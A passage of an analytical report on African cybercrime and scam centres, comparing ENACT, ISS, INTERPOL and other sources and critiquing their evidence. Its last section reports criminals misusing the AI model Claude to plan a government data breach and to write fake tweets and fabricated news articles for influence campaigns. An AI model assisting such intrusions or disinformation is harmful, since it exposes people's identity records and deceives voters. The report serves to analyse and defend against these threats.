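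Jason Tower explains the move more fully in an analysis for GI-TOC. By conservative estimates, recruiters have lured 10,000 to 15,000 Africans from at least 33 countries into South East Asian scam centres. Some returned home with knowledge and contacts that could help a syndicate open a local branch. Crackdowns in Asia give the syndicates a reason to leave, and they look for places with corruption and loose oversight of casinos, outsourcing firms and cryptocurrency. One network tried to establish itself in Uganda in the early 2020s, but the attempt ended when its leader, who was already wanted elsewhere, was arrested and extradited.

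GI-TOC lists 14 countries as particularly at risk. The strongest evidence comes from raids. Since late 2024, authorities in Nigeria and Ghana have raided centres involving more than 500 people of Chinese and South East Asian origin, and police have closed smaller operations in Zambia, Uganda, Eswatini, Angola and Egypt. That is seven countries, but the caption to Tower's map refers to raids in nine.

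The evidence for the other countries depends more on job advertisements on Telegram, where groups linked to Madagascar and other places have drawn over 40,000 participants. These advertisements show that someone is recruiting, but not that a compound exists. Underground payment systems used for scam money operate in at least ten of the 14 countries. The evidence for Madagascar is stronger because a Chinese man escaped from a compound in Antananarivo. Tower mentions about ten new casinos in Zimbabwe, several behind three-metre walls, which is a reason to inspect them but weak evidence of compounds.

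Tower wants African Union members to coordinate visas and border controls, learn to recognise the warning signs, and regulate casinos, digital payments and cryptocurrency exchanges more closely. The African Union's centre against trafficking and irregular migration has already met to plan a response to forced scamming in South East Asia. The focus on regulation makes sense because a scam compound needs buildings, visas, electricity and a way to move money, and inspectors can check all of these without waiting for a victim abroad to complain.

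### Police, protection and the new laws

Most African police forces lack advanced digital forensics laboratories, secure storage for digital evidence and the means to monitor networks in real time. Without the laboratories and storage, a seized phone may be useless as evidence. ENACT also blames laws that differ from country to country, systems that can't exchange data and limited access to evidence held by foreign platforms. In a case like Lusaka's, the callers, the victims and the messaging company may all be in different countries, and many investigations stall at this point.

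ENACT supports the diagnosis by citing a 0.41-point fall in the average law enforcement score since 2019. But the score covers all policing, so it is weak evidence that police are losing ground to cybercriminals in particular, and the country tables show that only about 0.04 points of the fall came after 2023. There has also been some progress, with Algeria widening the work of its central cybercrime unit and Benin creating a national cybercrime centre.

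A well-equipped unit can still fail if its superiors protect the suspects. State-embedded actors have scored highest of all actor types in every edition, and their average has risen by 0.65 points since 2019, to 7.25. ISS reports that their influence is "severe" in 48% of countries, or 26 of the 54. But the score covers every kind of organised crime, so it doesn't measure how often officials protect online fraud. Ogunade's account of police officers and bank staff in the Yahoo Boys' networks suggests that some do.

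Several of ENACT's ten action points relate to these problems. ENACT calls on governments to improve the technology of police and investigative bodies, build the capacity to collect and share data on organised crime, and invest in young people, who might otherwise join the fraudsters or become their victims. It wants the African Union to make organised crime a priority and align national laws. It also recommends that independent investigative bodies expose officials' links with criminals. This last proposal is the most important and the hardest to carry out, because these bodies would investigate some of the politicians who would have to create them. ENACT gives no cost estimates or deadlines, and its point on technology does not mention forensic laboratories, although the chapter identifies a shortage of them.

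Burkina Faso, Gambia, Nigeria and Zambia have strengthened their cybercrime laws, but ENACT warns that vague provisions in Gambia and Zambia could restrict online expression and the media. ENACT doesn't name the Gambian law or describe its provisions, and it cites a Freedom House review that covers events only up to May 2024. The concern about Zambia is easier to assess. According to New Lines Magazine, the country's Cyber Security Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish "false information" that causes "public ridicule" or damages a reputation, and allows the authorities to intercept communications and watch people in real time with few procedural checks.

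Zambian police used the same law against the Lusaka scam centre, so it has a legitimate purpose. But police don't need an offence of causing ridicule to raid a call centre, and Zambia could repeal that part without weakening its fight against fraud. Interception is a more difficult question because investigators may need it. Requiring a judge's approval would slow them somewhat, but it would also make it harder for a government to listen in on its critics. The magazine reports no case of Zambia using the law against a critic.

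### The end of ENACT

The Index was launched at ENACT's two-day closing review conference. The programme, *Responding to organised crime in Africa* (2025), lists a keynote by John Githongo, a Kenyan anti-corruption campaigner, on how state-embedded actors drive organised crime. It includes one talk on technology and AI, by an INTERPOL analyst, on a panel that also covered drugs and environmental crime. The second day covered the project's results and ways to continue the research, police assistance and media work.

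The Index will not appear again as a separate African report. GI-TOC will continue to score African countries in its Global Organized Crime Index, which covers 193 states and comes out every two years. This preserves the data and allows comparison with other regions, though a global report will have less room for a chapter like the one on cybercrime. In its conclusion, the 2025 Index names no successor for ENACT's police training or regional observatories.

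## ISS research after ENACT: job scams and AI-assisted attacks (2026)

ISS continued to study online fraud after ENACT's funding ended in January 2026. In August it published *Digital Deception* (Abba Ari, 2026), a study of Cameroon and Chad, neighbouring countries with very different levels of internet access. The study describes how fraudsters there use false job offers to take money and personal data, and why police struggle to catch them.

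The study appears to belong to another project, the Observatory on Organized Crime and Violence in Central Africa, which published it on its website. GI-TOC runs the Observatory with ISS, and it covers both countries. EU money probably paid for the study through the Observatory, which an ISS event notice, *Central Africa's escalating threats*, describes as "EU-funded". The study doesn't name a funder, and the ISS web page for *Digital deception* thanks only the institute's general donors, including the EU. ENACT was still running when the interviews took place in June 2025, but nothing in the study connects it to ENACT.

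Abba Ari draws on interviews with 80 people from law enforcement, cybersecurity, financial services, civil society and universities, along with some victims. The study also draws on monitoring of Facebook, WhatsApp and online forums for scam messages and fake profiles, and on reports from national agencies and international bodies. Abba Ari warns that 80 people are too few for definitive conclusions, and that under-reporting, security risks and the need to protect victims limited the data. Abba Ari doesn't say how many respondents came from each country or profession.

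### From job offer to trafficking

A typical scam begins with an offer of unskilled work abroad at an unusually high salary. The offer seems to come from a ministry, a multinational company or an international organisation, and the fraudsters may support it with forged contracts and work permits. In Cameroon they have invented a government programme, the "Special Youth Emergency Plan", and built fake websites for it.

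The scammers then try to win the victim's trust. Recruiters in the "Dubai Dream" and "Canada Job" scams bring people into WhatsApp groups, where fake beneficiaries describe their success. Other fraudsters copy the email addresses of real recruitment agencies or place false announcements on local radio, which rural listeners tend to trust.

The fraudsters then charge the victim a small fee for visa processing, and later more for paperwork or training, usually by mobile money. This is ordinary advance-fee fraud, but the fraudsters also learn from the payments who is most committed to the promised job. The "recruiter" also asks for identity documents and bank details as part of the application. Criminals can sell these or use them to impersonate the victim, so someone who stops paying may still be in danger.

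In the worst cases, traffickers take victims to the Gulf states, confiscate their passports and force them into labour or sex work. Abba Ari calls online scams the "primary recruitment mechanism" connecting cybercrime with trafficking, but gives no count of trafficked victims and describes no individual case, so "primary" is hard to justify, though the connection is real. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) describes a group in Cameroon that charged people from seven countries a "membership fee" for promised jobs or training. When they arrived, the group held them captive and made them earn their freedom by luring others. It had collected at least US$150,000. Cameroon was the destination in this case, whereas Abba Ari concentrates on people leaving.

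Abba Ari also suggests that scam profits may pay for weapons or fund armed groups. This is possible in a region with several conflicts, but the study gives no example.

### Cameroon and Chad compared

About 42% of Cameroonians were online in late 2025, compared with 13% of Chadians. Abba Ari argues that this is why scammers in Cameroon can use websites and long WhatsApp conversations, while those in Chad rely more on texts and calls, which reach even the cheapest phones. A text may claim that the recipient's account has been blocked and give a number to call. The person who answers then asks for a mobile money PIN. Other messages, often aimed at refugees and displaced people, offer urgent work with an oil company, a place in the army or paid work from an aid agency.

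| Interview results | Cameroon | Chad |
|---|---|---|
| Most often named crime | Job offers abroad (42%) | Mobile money fraud (47%) |
| Second | Mobile money fraud (38%) | Identity theft (33%) |
| Third | Romance scams (20%) | Job offers (20%) |
| Average loss per successful scam, CFA francs | 132,000 (about US$220) | 58,000 (about US$100) |
| Range of losses, CFA francs | 18,000 to 738,000 | 6,000 to 277,000 |
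| Respondents reporting links to foreign networks | 82% | 30% |

The percentages show respondents' views, not crime rates. In Cameroon, 42% of respondents named job fraud, which doesn't mean that it makes up 42% of the country's cybercrime. If half of the 80 people were in Cameroon, only one or two more people there named job fraud than mobile money fraud. The 27-point gap between mobile money fraud and job fraud in Chad is harder to attribute to chance, but it still depends on whom Abba Ari interviewed, since a mobile money agent and a trafficking specialist will see different crimes.

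The average losses also come from interviews, and the study doesn't report how many scams they cover. A few expensive cases could have raised the Cameroonian average. But the difference makes sense, because a fake visa costs more than most people keep in a mobile money account. Abba Ari adds that small frauds in Chad are so frequent that they do serious damage nationally, but doesn't say how many there are.

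Roughly 60% of respondents in each country named WhatsApp as the platform that criminals use most to start a scam. If Chadian fraud depended mainly on texts and calls, fewer respondents there should have named it. The question may explain this result, since four social media platforms account for all the answers, leaving none for texts or calls. The study therefore can't show how much more common those methods are in Chad.

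The study is also inconsistent about women. Abba Ari writes that they are "disproportionately represented among victims", yet they made up 45% of victims in the interview data from Cameroon and 49% in the data from Chad. Women may still face more of the romance scams and sexual exploitation, as Abba Ari argues, but these totals don't separate the types of fraud.

### The evidence for AI in the scams

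In Cameroon, 94% of respondents said that criminals' methods had changed, as did 87% in Chad. They described more personal approaches and messages with fewer mistakes, which raised suspicions of automated tools or AI. Abba Ari later presents AI as an established part of the business, writing that scammers now have flawless phishing messages, chatbots that handle many victims at once and, in some cases, cloned voices and deepfakes. The passage cites no source and gives no example from either country.

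Better spelling is weak evidence of AI. A fraudster can copy a well-written message from a colleague, and Abba Ari describes small groups that share scripts and templates. The study also reports that messages in the "Dubai Dream" and "Canada Job" scams often contain grammatical errors and switch between French and English. A free chatbot could have corrected these in seconds. Groups may work differently, and it would be surprising if none had tried AI by mid-2025. But the interviews support only a suspicion that scammers used AI, and they don't show whether it brought in more victims or money.

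### Why police can't find the callers

Most respondents (86%) said a lack of specialised training for investigators and judges made it hard to detect and prosecute cybercriminals, and 78% cited weak cooperation from telecom and technology companies. Smaller majorities cited outdated or poorly enforced laws (65%) and a lack of technical resources such as forensic software (60%).

Abba Ari concludes that missing skills and weak laws matter more than a lack of political will. The interviews can't really settle this, because political will is not among the four obstacles in the published ranking and officials have an obvious reason to blame training budgets rather than their own superiors. Elsewhere in the study, Abba Ari says that both states give cybercrime low priority and that corrupt officials sometimes help the criminals.

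Its account of how scammers hide their phones is more convincing because each step is easy to follow. Fraudsters buy prepaid SIM cards in bulk, often registered with false or stolen identity documents. They use a cheap handset for one round of scams and then throw it away. Internet calling services can make a foreign number look local. A scammer may also use a Cameroonian SIM card to call people in N'Djamena, Chad's capital, from across the border. Police then need help from another country's regulator and phone company. By the time the company receives the legal paperwork it requires, the number may no longer be in use.

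Even a quick answer may identify only the person whose identity card the scammer stole. INTERPOL had already found this problem in East African mobile money fraud. Police then have to work from screenshots and payment records, which seldom show where the caller is.

Chad is in a weaker position than Cameroon because it has no dedicated cybercrime police unit and its cybersecurity agency lacks a basic forensic laboratory. Cameroon has had a cybercrime law since 2010 and has an agency that trains officers and helps with forensics, but institutional rivalries limit what the agency shares with the police.

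### Recommendations and the two conventions

Abba Ari wants both countries to set up specialised police units with their own budgets, forensic laboratories and trained staff. Abba Ari also calls for training for judges and prosecutors, and for clear rules on preserving digital evidence, recording who has handled it and deciding whether a court can accept it. Many prosecutions fail because someone mishandled the evidence, according to the study, though it gives no number.

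The most useful proposal may be a central case database, which would collect reports from victims, banks and phone companies. Abba Ari wants it to work across borders. Police are unlikely to spend weeks on one complaint about 58,000 francs, but if a hundred victims report payments to the same account, police have a much bigger case and more clues.

AI detection looks less promising. Abba Ari suggests software that scans social media and online marketplaces for signs of fraud before anyone loses money. It could find fake job advertisements on public Facebook pages, but it would miss private WhatsApp groups and the texts and calls that, according to the study, are so important in Chad. Monitoring private messages would raise the surveillance problems that Sigsworth described in 2023. A country without a basic forensic laboratory should probably build one before it adopts AI detection.

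The study also recommends making fuller use of two treaties. One is the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that African countries can join. It sets common legal standards for cybercrime and helps members preserve and exchange electronic evidence and assist each other's investigations, including through contacts available at any hour. It took effect for Cameroon in April 2024, but Chad is not a member, so the two countries can't use it to exchange evidence.

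The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, had only seven ratifications in January 2020 and came into force in June 2023. Abba Ari wants both governments to put it into practice so that their laws meet a common minimum standard.

Treaty membership alone won't do much. In *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks, but its institutions can't yet act together quickly. Cameroon's experience supports this argument, since it has a law and an agency and has joined the Budapest Convention, yet enforcement is still weak.

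Abba Ari recommends public warnings, victim hotlines, and jobs and training for young people, including former scammers. These could help people who know that an offer looks suspicious but feel they have no better option. However, the recommendations do not address some of the study's findings. They include neither stricter SIM registration nor a requirement that Facebook or WhatsApp answer police requests faster.

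### INTERPOL's 2026 assessment

Also in August 2026, INTERPOL released its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, with much more dramatic numbers. INTERPOL had been an ENACT partner, but this report came from a separate INTERPOL project against cybercrime, with funding from the British foreign ministry. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries, received answers from 36 and added data from private security companies.

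Its most quoted finding, that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025, almost certainly refers to the share of countries that reported seeing AI in cybercrime, not the share of crimes. INTERPOL gets the figure by adding two survey answers about how often AI featured in cybercrime cases, "occasionally" (47%) and "frequently" (8%). To the nearest percent, those shares match 17 and three of the 36 countries. So 20 countries said they saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally, and only three of them saw it frequently. A country where police noticed AI in a handful of cases would count fully towards the 55%.

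INTERPOL doesn't define what counts as using AI beyond "in some capacity", which could cover anything from a translated email to a cloned voice. Police may also misjudge whether AI was used, since most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated material. They could miss a good deepfake or, like the respondents in Cameroon and Chad, suspect AI because a message is well written. The true share of cases could therefore be higher or lower than the survey's 55%.

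INTERPOL reports that losses to cybercrime in Africa rose from US$192 million in 2024 to US$484 million in 2025, citing a Microsoft report. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits the same numbers to the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) gives the exact dollar amounts, citing INTERPOL, as losses in the cases behind two police operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. INTERPOL's figures for the whole continent are therefore its own totals for the cases behind those two operations.

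The totals depend on which cases the police chose and how big they were. They also include victims outside Africa, since INTERPOL described the 2024 losses as "worldwide". INTERPOL attributes US$300 million in losses to one Zambia-based network that police dismantled during Serengeti 2.0. If the 2025 total includes this case, the others add up to about US$185 million, slightly less than in 2024, so this one investigation could explain the whole increase. INTERPOL also estimates at least US$5 billion in direct damage for 2025, but does not reconcile this with the much lower total. Neither this estimate nor the Index's mistaken US$3 billion is a reliable total for Africa.

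In INTERPOL's survey, 26 countries (72% of those surveyed) reported the presence of scam centres. Five chose "slightly present", and the other 21 reported a moderate or stronger presence. These answers are police perceptions, and INTERPOL doesn't say how many centres had been found. Still, the answers suggest that the problem extends well beyond the countries where GI-TOC had reported raids.

Other parts of the assessment contain careless errors. It gives 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0, while INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reported 1,209. It calls PromptLock, ransomware that uses AI to write its own code, an emerging strain, but three pages later says that academics created it as a concept.

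The report gives a specific African case of AI fraud, which ENACT's last Index did not. A deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan promoted a false investment scheme that took more than US$2 million before the authorities intervened. The video used a familiar face to make an old kind of fraud more believable, much as the fake motorcycle page in Kenya had done without AI.

INTERPOL's findings on policing agree with Abba Ari's. Of the agencies surveyed, 94% lacked sufficient digital forensic tools and 89% called cross-border cooperation the biggest barrier to successful investigations. Only 13 African countries had ratified the Budapest Convention, and they used its round-the-clock contacts inconsistently. INTERPOL wants standard forensic equipment, training in recognising AI-generated material and formal agreements with phone and financial companies. Abba Ari's recommendations leave out SIM cards,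 but INTERPOL calls for biometric checks when they are registered. These checks would make false registrations harder, but criminals could steal the fingerprints or face scans that phone companies would then hold for millions of customers.

Another recommendation is that police publish the number of cases they resolve, the assets they recover and the evidence that courts accept. This would cost little compared with a forensic laboratory and would supply some of the figures missing since Shaw's 2017 report.

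### Karen Allen on AI-assisted attacks

ISS returned to AI in October with Karen Allen's *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), an article on attacks against governments. Allen discusses a September threat report from Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had investigated people who misused Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and political influence campaigns.

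The most serious breach was at a government technology authority in an unnamed North African country. Attackers used Claude to gather information, carry out reconnaissance and build the infrastructure for the break-in. They exposed more than 300,000 national identity records and data on over 500,000 companies. Criminals could use records like these for the identity fraud that Abba Ari and INTERPOL describe, though Allen doesn't report that anyone has.

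This is stronger evidence of AI in an attack than a well-written scam message, because Anthropic can examine what people asked its model to do. But Allen's account of the breach relies on Anthropic alone, and the authority would be better placed to confirm what the attackers took. Allen also does not explain how much work Claude saved the attackers or whether they could have carried out the attack without it. People were still involved in most intrusions, and Justin Hornsby, a technology executive, told Allen that fully automated attacks were not happening "quite yet".

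Allen finds the influence campaigns even more striking. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets posing as ordinary people's spontaneous opinions ahead of the 2027 elections. Investigators also found 318 fabricated articles on fake news sites in a network involving the Democratic Republic of Congo. These counts measure the campaigns' output, not how many people read or believed it. Allen also repeats INTERPOL's 55% figure as a share of all reported cybercrimes, which makes AI crime seem better measured than it is.

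Her main recommendation is that companies and governments share intelligence about threats. An AI company may notice someone using its model to study a government network before the government does. A quick warning could give officials time to fix the weakness, if the company knows whom to contact and someone in government can act on it.

South Africa still lacks an obvious contact of this kind. The government promised a state-led Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre in its national cybersecurity policy a decade ago but has not set it up. Banks and government departments sometimes share information informally, but systematic sharing is slow. A newer centre of excellence, led by the private sector, could pass on warnings, but only the state can order its departments to act on them.
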